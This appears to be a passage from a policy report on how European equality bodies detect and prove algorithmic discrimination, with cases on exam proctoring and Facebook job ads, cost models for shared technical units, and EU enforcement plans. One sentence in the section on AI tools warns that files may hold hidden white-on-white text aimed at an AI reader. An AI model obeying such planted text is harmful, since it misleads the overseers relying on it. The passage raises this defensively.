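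The Institute's reasons for rejecting the university's defence are useful to any office that receives similar assurances. *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, 2022) explains that the supplier had commissioned a study that found no problem, but that nobody outside could read it. The university had also checked its own log data, but had not properly compared the student with others. The Institute gave it ten weeks to improve its defence.

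In October 2023 the Institute ruled that Pocornie's problems had causes other than discrimination, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, as Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reported. The new evidence included a statistical report by one of the university's professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which had helped Pocornie bring the case, and argued that it did not show that the software was free of discrimination. The Institute judged only her case, not the software in general, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023).

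The campaigners took this as a sign of how hard such cases are to prove. The Institute's choice is easier to defend than they allow, because Pocornie complained about what had happened to her, and a bad connection is a valid explanation for that. The ruling is weaker on the period before the exams. The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software first, because the university had relied on what Proctorio told it in the rush of the pandemic. Other organisations could read this as permission to buy a system without checking it.

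Pocornie did win on one point, which required no statistics. The university had left her complaint unanswered for seven months, which the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologises to her but describes the finding as one of insufficient care.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, could not inspect the algorithm that decides who sees job advertisements on Facebook, so in 2022 and 2023 it bought advertisements in several countries and looked at who saw them. Men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for jobs that men typically do, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs like preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

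Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took these figures to the Institute. Their petition described the algorithm as a black box, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, an account by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that the research established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had failed to refute it.

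The Institute treated the algorithm's learning from users' clicks as the problem, because it can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Meta does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, so one could say that the gap reflects men's and women's own choices, but Meta acknowledged that gender can be among the data the algorithm uses. In the Institute's view, Meta therefore had a duty to monitor and counteract stereotyping, and it had not shown that it did so, Prakken d'Oliveira reported after the ruling. A company that has never measured the gap is thus in a worse position than one that has measured and reduced it.

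On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found Facebook's job-advertising algorithm discriminatory, after two women's organisations filed a complaint that used Global Witness's findings. It gave Meta three months to make sure the advertisements reach people without discrimination, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

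| Case | Who supplied the technical evidence | Answer from the respondent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, credit score | The Ombudsman's own inquiry into the scoring factors | Economic reasons | Binding ban, with a conditional fine |
| Netherlands, exam software | Academic researchers for the student; one of its own professors for the university | Poor connection, glasses | No discrimination by the software |
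| Netherlands, Facebook | Global Witness | Nothing that refuted the figures | Indirect discrimination, not binding |
| France, Facebook | Global Witness | Rejected the ruling | Indirect discrimination, three months to act |

In both Dutch cases, the complainants relied on general figures about a system they could not inspect. The university won because it could explain what had happened to one person on particular days. Meta could not use this defence because the complaint came from organisations and concerned the algorithm's effect on everybody. An equality body that can act in its own name should probably bring the general claim whenever it has one, and use the individual's story as an illustration.

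### Where the method stops working

The claimant still has to get past the second step, and a single refusal rarely shows a pattern. Pocornie saw the error message, but the woman with the high fraud score sees only a letter about her benefit. The Netherlands Institute advises people who can't understand a decision to ask the organisation whether it used an algorithm and how the algorithm works, and to come to the Institute if the answer does not satisfy them. Capellà Ricart (2024) argues in *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* that equality bodies can take over the work of detecting discrimination from the individual, because they receive information from many people. This works only if staff notice that several complaints are about the same system.

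Some bodies may not be able to use the rule. The directives exclude criminal proceedings from it, and they let member states drop it where the court or authority has to investigate the facts itself. An office with a duty to investigate may therefore have to find the evidence that a claimant in court could demand from the other side.

Winning a case may also change nothing, because the Netherlands Institute's decisions are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). Still, a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, summarises an evaluation of the Institute and reports that respondents take measures after more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination. The evaluation, *Evaluatie College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (van Dijk, Dijkzeul and de Baaij, 2025),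 covers 2017 to 2022, and most respondents in those years were presumably ordinary employers, shops and schools. A company like Meta has more to lose by changing its system and less to fear from a Dutch recommendation. The letter also reports that the Institute has a large number of contacts with the public but issues only about 150 rulings a year, covering all kinds of discrimination.

The hardest limit is that a shifted burden of proof helps only when someone can compare groups that the law protects. Mittelstadt lists discrimination against new, unprotected groups as an open problem for equality bodies. A model that marks down people who own an old phone or shop at night may treat them unfairly without breaking any equality law. Errors and safety failures that affect all groups equally also fall outside equality law. Robodebt credited people with wages they had never earned, whatever their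 sex or origin, and a diagnostic tool that misses one tumour in five in every group does not discriminate. An ombudsman can still criticise an agency for failing to give reasons, and a court may annul the decision for it, but the law does not presume in either case that the score was wrong.

### Borrowed evidence

Outsiders supplied most of the technical evidence in these cases. Published research took the least effort to use, because the Institute only had to read it. It was also general, so it could raise a suspicion about Proctorio but not show what had happened in one student's exams. Academics who examine a particular system need time, data and usually a grant, and they may have ties to the parties. The professor who wrote the VU's report, for example, worked for the VU. The statistics may still be right, but an equality body would want someone else to repeat the analysis.

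Journalists can bring a case to the regulator's attention, as they did in Sweden. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Proctorio herkent zwarte mensen vaker niet*, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported shortly before the Dutch ruling that Proctorio more often fails to recognise Black people, at a time when the education minister was telling parliament there was no evidence that the software discriminates. Journalists' work costs the regulator nothing, but editors choose systems that make a good story, and reporters who promised a source confidentiality may be unable to hand over the data behind an article. A body that can't obtain the data should use the article as a reason to ask the organisation for its own figures.

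Campaign groups have an interest in the results of their tests, and in the Dutch case Global Witness was both the tester and one of the complainants. A regulator can address this by checking the method. Anyone, including Meta, could buy the same advertisements and count the audience again. Global Witness ran its tests in six countries, including India and South Africa, according to a CNN report on the website of TV station KVIA, so an office with a small budget could get evidence that it would never have paid for. But the office cannot decide what the group tests next, and perhaps no group will want to test a provincial benefits model.

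An office can commission an expert to answer its specific question. At an illustrative rate of €1,000 a day, 25 days of work would cost €25,000, about a third of the yearly cost of a specialist in the earlier rough calculation. For one or two cases a year, this is cheaper than a post. However, the office has to write a precise brief, and people who know hiring software well often work for the firms that sell it. The contract should require the expert to declare such clients, keep the provider's file confidential, and hand over the code and working notes. It should also let the office publish the findings. The study that Proctorio's maker commissioned did not help the university because it was secret, and an equality body that relied on a secret study would meet the same objection.

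### Guides and training

Somebody in the office still has to recognise a case and ask the right questions, and two recent projects try to teach this. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote one of them, a guide to the AI Act, for Equinet in 2024, with funding from Germany's federal equality body. He considers a provider's self-assessment weaker than an outside check, so he wants equality bodies to read these assessments. Much of the guide explains how to find bias in the performance measures and data in a technical file. It also covers the file on a general-purpose model, the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must write, and the provider's monitoring after sale.

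Mittelstadt's guide also recommends studying technical standards. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations for standards in ten areas, including dataset quality, accuracy and human oversight. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the AI Act, and they will largely determine how much detail its file contains. A caseworker who knows what the standard requires can see what is missing from the file without understanding the model. But the guide describes Article 77 as it stood before the Digital Omnibus, so a reader who follows it exactly could send a request to the wrong place.

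The other project involved Unia in Belgium, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman in Finland and the Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality in Portugal. The Council of Europe ran it from 2024 to 2026 with EU money. It produced a study of legal protection, the handbook by Shrishak and Pénicaud, training for the three bodies and a method for assessing cases. The method takes a caseworker through finding out whether a case may involve AI, investigating how the AI was used, and choosing a remedy. Staff from several countries tried a draft in workshops in Brussels on 15 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026). The finished version is available in English and five other languages.

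It is unknown whether any of this works. The project's main page, the Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies*, lists what the three bodies are "expected" to be able to do, and the results it presents are publications. The evidence behind the handbook is also modest. Shrishak and Pénicaud drew on legal research and five interviews, which is reasonable for a legal guide but can't show that readers do better after reading it.

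Testing whether the training works would not be expensive. The trainers could give caseworkers twenty old complaint files, some involving an algorithm, and count how many of those they spot before and after the course. More simply, Unia could check whether staff fill in the AI field on its intake form more often after the training. If they don't within a year, either there are few such complaints or the training has not changed what staff do, and rereading a sample of files would show which.

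### AI tools for overseers

A small office can now also get technical help from AI. Current models read a 200-page file in minutes, and they write and run the code for an outcome test, which used to take a statistician an afternoon. They can also produce test material, such as 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year, for an office that has permission to submit them to a hiring tool.

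Public auditors have started to work this way. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, devoted much of the first 2026 issue of its journal to AI, with articles by its own staff and Estonia's audit office on AI in audit work. In the editorial (ECA Journal, 2026), Gaston Moonen describes language models' checks on the accuracy of information as "far from 'error-proof'", and reviewing their output as daunting, partly because they invent things and partly because they produce so much. This is an experienced auditor's opinion and gives no error rates. It is also about AI-generated information in general, and an office that asks narrow questions can make the review much easier.

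Suppose a model draws 30 facts from a provider's file and gets each one wrong 3% of the time, a hypothetical rate. The list then has about a 60% chance of containing at least one error. If the office has told the model to give a page number for every fact, a caseworker can check all 30 in an hour or two. Omissions are harder to catch because checking the list does not reveal them. The office can find more of them by giving the model a fixed set of questions, such as whether the provider tested each protected group, and searching the file by hand wherever the model finds no answer.

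A caseworker who cannot read the code can still test it. She can ask for two invented datasets of 10,000 claimants, one with a seven-point gap in flag rates between two groups and one with no gap, and run the code on both. If it does not report gaps of about seven points and about zero, something is wrong. This test catches mistakes in the calculation but not mistakes about the data. For example, if the agency deletes refused claims from its records after a year, the figures will be misleading even if the code is correct, and she can find this out only by asking the agency.

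The office must also be careful where it sends the file. Pasting a provider's documentation into a commercial chatbot could breach the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and pasting in claimants' records could breach the GDPR. It is safer to use a supplier whose contract forbids it to keep or reuse the material, or to run a model on the office's own computers. Neither requires a machine-learning specialist, though the second needs a capable IT department. An office investigating a model maker's own hiring tool should not rely on that company's model to read the evidence. The file may also contain text written to influence an AI reader, for example in white letters on a white page, which is another reason to check the answers against the visible text.

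These tools do not give an office access to records it lacks. If the agency withholds its outcome records, neither the lawyer nor an AI model can analyze them. The office is also responsible for its findings, so if a company challenges them in court, a member of staff must be able to explain the comparison behind them and why it was the right one.

In the Amsterdam case, a model could have checked the professor's statistics overnight and probably listed their weaknesses. But the Institute itself had to decide whether to judge one student's exams or the software as a whole, and the outcome depended more on that decision than on the statistics.

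## Shared technical units

An office without a statistician can use AI tools to compare outcomes, but it still needs a specialist to inspect a supplier's code or defend a disputed test in court. Most rights bodies would need such a specialist only occasionally. A shared technical unit, a team of specialists that serves several authorities instead of belonging to one, spares each of them from hiring its own.

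### How much sharing saves

Suppose nine rights bodies, the number Ireland has, each need one technical test every two years on average, and each test takes a specialist 60 days. Together they need 4.5 tests a year, or 270 days of work. If each body hires its own specialist, who works 200 days a year, they pay for 1,800 days and need only 15% of them for tests.

Two shared specialists can finish six tests a year, but some years bring more requests than others. If the requests arrive independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events with a known average rate. The probability of exactly k requests in a year is:

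P(k) = e^(−4.5) × 4.5^k ÷ k!

The probabilities of zero to six requests add up to 83%, so in about one year in six, two specialists would get more work than they can finish. The table also uses the earlier calculation's invented cost of €80,000 a year per specialist.

| Arrangement | Tests it can finish in a year | Chance that requests exceed that | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate specialists | 3 at each body | 0.2% at each body | €720,000 |
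| One shared specialist | 3 | 66% | €80,000 |
| Two shared specialists | 6 | 17% | €160,000 |
| Three shared specialists | 10 | 0.7% | €240,000 |

A single shared specialist would fall further behind every year, because average demand exceeds the three tests one specialist can complete in a year. Three specialists would cost a third as much as nine and would almost never have a backlog at the end of the year.

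The saving is much smaller when the alternative is hiring a contractor. At the illustrative rate of €1,000 a day, 270 days of outside work would cost €270,000, slightly more than employing three people. A unit also has the advantage over contractors that its staff keep the code and experience from one test to the next and don't sell their services to the companies they examine.

The table assumes that specialists do nothing but test. If they spent 30% of their time on advice and training, two of them would have 280 days a year left to meet 270 days of demand for tests, and any busy year would leave a backlog. Three could finish seven tests a year, and requests would exceed that in about one year in twelve.

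Requests may also arrive together. If agencies in many fields use the same fraud-detection product and a newspaper reports that it flags foreign-born people too often, all nine bodies may ask for a test in the same month. Nine separate tests would take 540 days of work, which is 16 months for two specialists and almost 11 for three. Bodies with their own specialists would each finish in under four months.

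A shared unit can shorten the work if it notices that all nine cases involve the same product. If 40 of the 60 days for each test go into understanding the product and 20 into the agency's own records, the nine tests take 220 days in total, and two specialists finish in less than seven months. The unit's agreements with its clients must allow it to reuse what it learned about the product. Sharing also adds a risk, because a unit that misunderstands the product repeats the mistake in all nine cases.

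### France's PEReN

France has run a shared unit for digital regulation since 2020. The unit, PEReN (the centre of expertise for digital platform regulation), does data science for government departments and independent regulators. The French Ministry of Culture said the team had about twenty data scientists and engineers around the time of PEReN's 2021 activity report.

The unit launched 70 projects in 2023, according to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023*. A team of 20 would have had fewer than 60 person-days for each, though the team had probably grown by then and many projects were advice on draft laws rather than tests. PEReN helped the media regulator, Arcom, write technical requirements for age checks on pornography sites. It also tested generative AI systems in real conditions and built a prototype browser filter that blocks fraudulent websites. It publishes some of its code and tries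 to build tools that one regulator can reuse after another has put staff time into them.

PEReN's work for Arcep, the telecoms regulator, comes closer to an audit. In 2025 the two measured what drives the energy use of prompts to several AI models, according to Arcep's account of the year. PEReN also ran technical tests for a report on how generative AI affects the open internet, which Arcep counts among its main achievements.

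None of these projects tested a public agency's scoring model on behalf of an ombudsman or equality body. PEReN may have done such work without publishing it, because it leaves some confidential projects out of its reports. But its legal powers focus on online platforms. According to a French government reply published by the European Commission (2025), PEReN can collect publicly accessible data from certain online services wherever the company is based. A benefits agency's internal fraud score is not publicly accessible, so the body investigating it would first have to obtain the records.

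PEReN has no budget line of its own. Temporary government funds helped start it, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise now pays for its staff and running costs. The 2023 report calls for dedicated resources to secure the unit's future. Its director had already described its means as modest for its tasks (ActuIA, 2022). The regulators that use PEReN pay little under this arrangement, but one directorate could shrink the unit without asking any of them.

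The government also wants PEReN to support the AI Act. In September 2025, two parts of the economy ministry drew up a plan that divides market surveillance among many authorities. The chart by DGCCRF and DGE (2025) shows PEReN and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, as a shared technical base for all of them. *EU AI Act Implementation*, which describes the plan before its official adoption, attributes the pooling to a possible shortage of recruits and limited budgets.

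The plan helps the authorities that supervise AI systems. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, would be one of them and could use the pool directly. The Defender of Rights, the ombudsman and equality body, is not listed as a supervisor in the published part of the chart, so it would have to request a test from the competent authority under Article 77. That authority would then call on PEReN.

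### Other units, working and planned

Elsewhere in Europe, the shared units already operating mostly coordinate regulators or write guidance. Legislation also provides for units that would test AI systems on request, but most of these are not yet operating.

| Unit | Stage | Whom it serves | What it does or is meant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board's pool of experts | Working since 2022 | Data protection authorities | Has produced a website inspection tool and a checklist for auditing AI |
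| Dutch data protection authority's algorithm department | Working since 2023 | Other Dutch supervisors | Publishes reports on AI risks and advises, for example the justice inspectors who examined OXREC |
| UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Working | Its four member regulators | Joint research and yearly work plans |
| AI Act's scientific panel | Provided for in law | The AI Office and national market surveillance authorities | Independent advice, and warnings about risky general-purpose models |
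| Union testing support structures | Provided for in law | Market surveillance authorities, the Commission and the AI Board | Tests and technical advice |
| German coordination and competence centre | Planned, within the Federal Network Agency | Authorities that apply the AI Act | Help with difficult technical and legal questions |
| AI Office of Ireland | Established in 2026 | The fifteen competent authorities | Helps them find expert advice |

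The Dutch department started in 2023 with €1 million in extra funding, which the government planned to raise to €3.6 million by 2026. At €80,000 a person, €3.6 million would pay for 45 people, although the department also needs money for research and publications. The Dutch government funds a permanent team, whereas the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) mostly brings in outside experts for particular projects. A pool of outside experts can cover many subjects cheaply, but a national authority cannot count on the same expert being free for its next case.

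The scientific panel is designed for about 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. Member states may ask them for help with enforcement and may have to pay for it. The Digital Omnibus changed the fee rule in 2026. The Commission had proposed charging member states the same rate it pays the experts, which would let a small authority estimate the bill before asking for help. An equality body has no direct right to help from the panel or the testing support structures, because both work for market surveillance authorities and EU institutions. It is unclear whether either has examined a system for a national authority.

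Britain's forum brings together the regulators for financial services, data protection, communications and competition. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that the forum is in its sixth year and that its plan for 2026/27 covers AI agents, cybersecurity and shared financial data. Its early work on quantum computing influenced later recommendations on how to regulate the technology. The Netherlands and Ireland have similar forums. These forums help regulators that already have specialists avoid contradicting one another. Britain's equality body is not a member of the British forum, and a small ombudsman could not send the forum a model to test.

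The AI Office of Ireland got its chairwoman and board in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The Irish Act does not specify what helping authorities find experts involves, which could be anything from keeping a list of consultants to employing a laboratory. Only two of Ireland's nine rights bodies are also competent authorities, so the other seven need an explicit right to use whatever the Office sets up.

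### One request through a unit

Suppose that in 2031 an equality body suspects that a benefits agency's fraud score singles out people born abroad. The technical file does not show whether this is true, so the body uses its right under Article 77 to request a test. The market surveillance authority agrees and asks the country's shared technical unit for help.

If the equality body asks the unit only to "test the model for bias", the unit has to choose the groups, the period and the measure itself, and it may choose whatever is easiest to calculate. The equality body should ask a specific question, such as how often the score wrongly flagged foreign-born claimants in 2029 and 2030 compared with everyone else. The unit can then say whether the agency's records allow that comparison and, if not, what they would need to contain. The two should agree on the wording before anyone sees the results.

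The ministers who supervise PEReN approve its yearly work programme, according to ActuIA. The unit's report for 2023 separates the projects its partners submitted from those it accepted, and records that some were postponed to the following year. This is a sensible way to run a busy team, but it would be awkward here because the ministers who approve the programme belong to the government whose model the equality body suspects. A unit that tests public agencies' systems needs a published rule for ordering requests, based for example on how many people a system affects and how long a request has waited. Its clients could appoint the board that applies the rule.

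**Seeing confidential material.** The AI Act's confidentiality rules bind everyone involved in applying it, including the unit's staff, but don't by themselves entitle the unit to receive the supplier's secrets. The authority should therefore name the unit as its technical adviser when it orders the test. The unit also needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to handle claimants' records, which usually means a contract under which it acts only on the authority's instructions and deletes the records afterwards. If the unit works on the agency's premises, the records never have to leave the building. The equality body may need only the totals for each group, the method and the unit's explanation.

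The shared unit should sign a technical report that describes the data, the method, the result and its margin of error. The equality body signs the finding on discrimination, because only it has the mandate to make one. If the market surveillance authority concludes that the provider also breached the AI Act, it signs a separate decision. If the unit declared the score discriminatory, the agency could easily object that no law gives the unit authority to decide that.

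If a test is challenged in court, the agency's lawyers will probably attack the figures. The specialist who produced them is the best person to explain them, but may have left by then. An Italian court annulled the fine on OpenAI 16 months after the regulator imposed it, and France's highest administrative court ruled on Google's cookies 13 months after the CNIL's decision. The unit therefore has to keep code and notes that a colleague can use, and reserve time for hearings. If each of the 4.5 tests a year led to ten days of court work, the unit would lose 45 days, almost enough for another test.

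The legal body also has to pay its own lawyers for the appeal. Sharing specialists does not help a small office that drops a sound finding because it can't afford to defend it.

### Where sharing fails

A large regulator can crowd out small ones. Suppose a data protection authority that needs eight tests a year joins the nine bodies in the calculation. The unit's three specialists can still do ten tests a year. If the authority always goes first, the other bodies share the remaining two tests, though they request 4.5 a year, and their queue keeps growing even though they helped pay for the unit.

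PEReN's director wrote in the 2023 report that supporting the European Commission's enforcement of its platform laws, under a partnership agreement, would remain a priority in 2024. The report does not show that any smaller client had to wait as a result. Still, a client with a formal agreement has a stronger claim on the staff's time than an ombudsman who calls once every two years. Reserving part of the unit's time for small bodies would protect them but leave some days idle when they have no requests. The unit could fill those days with work that has no deadline, such as preparing test methods for widely used products.

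Conflicts of interest are as much a problem for a shared unit as for a hired expert. Zenner and Koomen warn that outside experts with undisclosed ties give companies a way to influence their own regulators. They propose an agency in which every adviser would list current and past commercial relationships in a standing register. Advisers would have to wait before working on a matter involving a former client, and a well-founded complaint would lead to a hearing before an independent board.

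A national unit could adopt the same rules, but acting on a disclosure is harder in a small team. If one of three specialists used to work for the provider, excluding her removes a third of the staff, and perhaps the only person who understands the product. The unit could borrow a specialist from another country's unit for that case, but it should make the agreement beforehand because an expert from abroad will need clearance to see the file.

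Public employers have interests too. A unit inside the economy ministry might hesitate to embarrass another ministry or a promising national company, even if nobody tells it to, because specialists who want promotion can guess which findings would be unwelcome. A right for the regulators that use the unit to publish its technical reports in full, apart from personal data and trade secrets, can reduce this risk.

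The most serious problem for a regulator without specialists is that it may be unable to use the shared unit at all. Its staff may not recognise a case that needs a test, or may ask the unit the wrong question. When the unit replies, they can't tell whether the answer settles the legal point. For example, a lawyer who reads "no statistically significant difference" may close the case without asking whether the regulator supplied enough records to detect one.

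### Should each body keep one specialist?

One remedy would be for each regulator to employ a specialist to recognise cases for the shared unit, write the briefs and check the answers. The shared unit would do the testing.

Giving every regulator its own intermediary defeats the purpose of sharing as a general rule. Nine intermediaries and three shared specialists would cost €960,000 to cover 270 days of tests a year. That is a third more than nine separate hires, who could run the tests themselves and still be idle for most of the year. The intermediaries would also have nobody to check their work and little technical practice to keep their skills current, problems that already make small teams hard to keep.

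Giving each body its own specialist post makes more sense for some bodies than for others. A data protection authority or a large combined body such as France's Defender of Rights can keep a specialist busy all year with technical files, complaints about automated decisions and advice to colleagues, but Ireland's Ombudsman for the Defence Forces cannot.

It would be cheaper for the unit to assign each small body a regular contact who visits for two days a month. For nine bodies this takes 216 days a year, or about one additional post, and brings the unit to four people and €320,000. The contact could read new complaints with the caseworkers and help them frame a request. If the confidentiality rules allow it, she might also notice when complaints to different bodies concern the same software.

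Because she works for the unit, she has a reason to defend a colleague's poor test, and the small body has nobody else to ask. Each body would therefore still need a lawyer or caseworker with enough training in statistics to ask how many records the unit used, which groups it compared and what it could not test. This person wouldn't need a machine-learning degree and could do other work for most of the week. The body should also have money for an outside opinion in important or disputed cases.

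### The Irish proposal for an expert pool

ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), by Kris Shrishak, recommends that one central supervisory authority, such as the Data Protection Commission, employ enough technical experts to support the other market surveillance authorities, the sector regulators and the rights bodies. It also recommends a pool of independent technical, legal and fundamental rights experts whom the supervisors and rights bodies can consult for specialised help.

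Combining permanent staff with a pool of experts addresses some of the weaknesses of each. The staff can handle ordinary requests and remember earlier cases, while the pool supplies knowledge too rare to keep in-house. Rights bodies would be named as users of both, whereas the French plan describes a service for supervisors. ICCL also wants the authorities to share information with rights bodies under a clear legal basis, because without one the experts could not pass on much of what they learn.

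ICCL goes further than Zenner and Koomen on conflicts of interest. It would bar from the pool any expert with an objective or even a perceived conflict involving a company that the AI Act regulates. Since the Act covers companies that sell or use AI in many fields, a strict reading of this rule could exclude most people with industry experience and some academics with company grants. A rule limited to the company under investigation and its direct competitors would leave more candidates. It would need to include competitors because their consultants also have an interest in the result.

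The submission gives no budget or headcount, but it calls for separate staff to supervise regulatory sandboxes so that this work does not take people away from enforcement. The same protection would suit a shared technical unit, because companies seeking advice are likely to contact it more often than equality bodies requesting tests.

### A European digital agency

In September 2026, Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and the analyst Maria Koomen set out a plan to pool enforcement at EU level. They count 315 bodies that help to carry out 171 EU digital laws. Many of these bodies lack "the staff, expertise, or independence to act consistently", Koomen told Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*.

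*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) sets out a plan that starts with a cooperation forum in 2027, modelled on the British one. The forum would bring together the EU-level bodies for data protection, platforms, AI, competition and other digital fields. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would attend only as an observer, and equality bodies would have no seat. Zenner and Koomen accept that such a forum can't bind anyone and see it mainly as a cheap way to build trust and common methods.

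Under a plan for the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, an existing executive agency that manages health and digital funding would become a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would investigate, audit and fine the largest platforms and providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission would still decide which companies fall under the strictest rules. The longer-term plan is to change the EU treaties to make such agencies fully independent.

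The agency would have 450 to 500 staff for about 20 to 24 companies. Zenner and Koomen reach this number by assigning ten employees to each company in each of four fields, copying the ratio of the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. A company that falls under all four fields counts four times:

| Field | Companies | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of dominant digital firms | 7 | 70 |
| Online safety | 17–18 | 180 |
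| General-purpose AI and data processing | 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | 7–8 | 80 |

The 140 people for AI and data would be almost four times the 36 staff that Stan reported in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July 2026. Most would not be new recruits, since the plan moves about 350 people from the Commission's enforcement teams and hires only 100 to 150. But the 350 are planned posts, not current staff, and Zenner and Koomen themselves report that the Commission is 76% short of the staff it needs for one of its platform laws. If the shortage persists, the agency would have to recruit far more people, partly from national authorities that already struggle to keep specialists.

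Size seems to help regulators. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries that found larger ones do better work. The study measured quality by reputation, though, and competition authorities differ from bodies that audit benefit systems.

Despite this, Bruegel recommends an independent agency only for the Digital Services Act. It objects to one for the AI Act mainly because the rules are still changing. The Commission's original proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and by late 2025 the Commission already wanted to amend the Act. While the rules are changing, Bruegel wants the people who know the cases to stay close to those who draft the law. It expects even an agency limited to the Digital Services Act to take three to four years to set up.

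EU law is another obstacle. Under the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 court ruling, the EU can't give an agency wide discretion that amounts to making policy. Later rulings allow agencies some discretion if the law sets clear limits and courts can review their decisions. Zenner and Koomen think the agency they propose could meet these conditions but admit that some constitutional tension would remain. Governments have also resisted giving up powers or paying for new EU bodies. Ireland has protected its role as host to the big American platforms, and Germany has protected the powers of its federal and state authorities.

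The agency would solve few of the rights bodies' everyday problems, because Zenner and Koomen leave domestic cases, such as a Dutch probation tool or a Swedish benefits model, with national authorities. Joint teams would let national officials work alongside the agency's specialists and bring what they learn back to their own authorities, but an authority with one specialist could hardly spare that person for months.

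A rights body could gain more in cases about a hiring tool that a model maker sells across Europe. If the agency took over the AI Office's supervision, it would have more specialists to run the tests that rights bodies request. It would also receive requests from 27 countries, and one from an equality body in Malta would compete with investigations into the world's largest companies. The plan sets deadlines for each stage of the agency's own cases, and a case escalates automatically when the agency misses one. The plan would need a similar deadline for requests from rights bodies, because the AI Act does not set one today.

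The AI Act requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and the need for a dedicated EU agency by August 2029. Governments can set up national units under their own laws without waiting for either review. A unit could start with three or four specialists, a right for fundamental rights bodies to call on them, and a fair rule for the order in which requests are handled.
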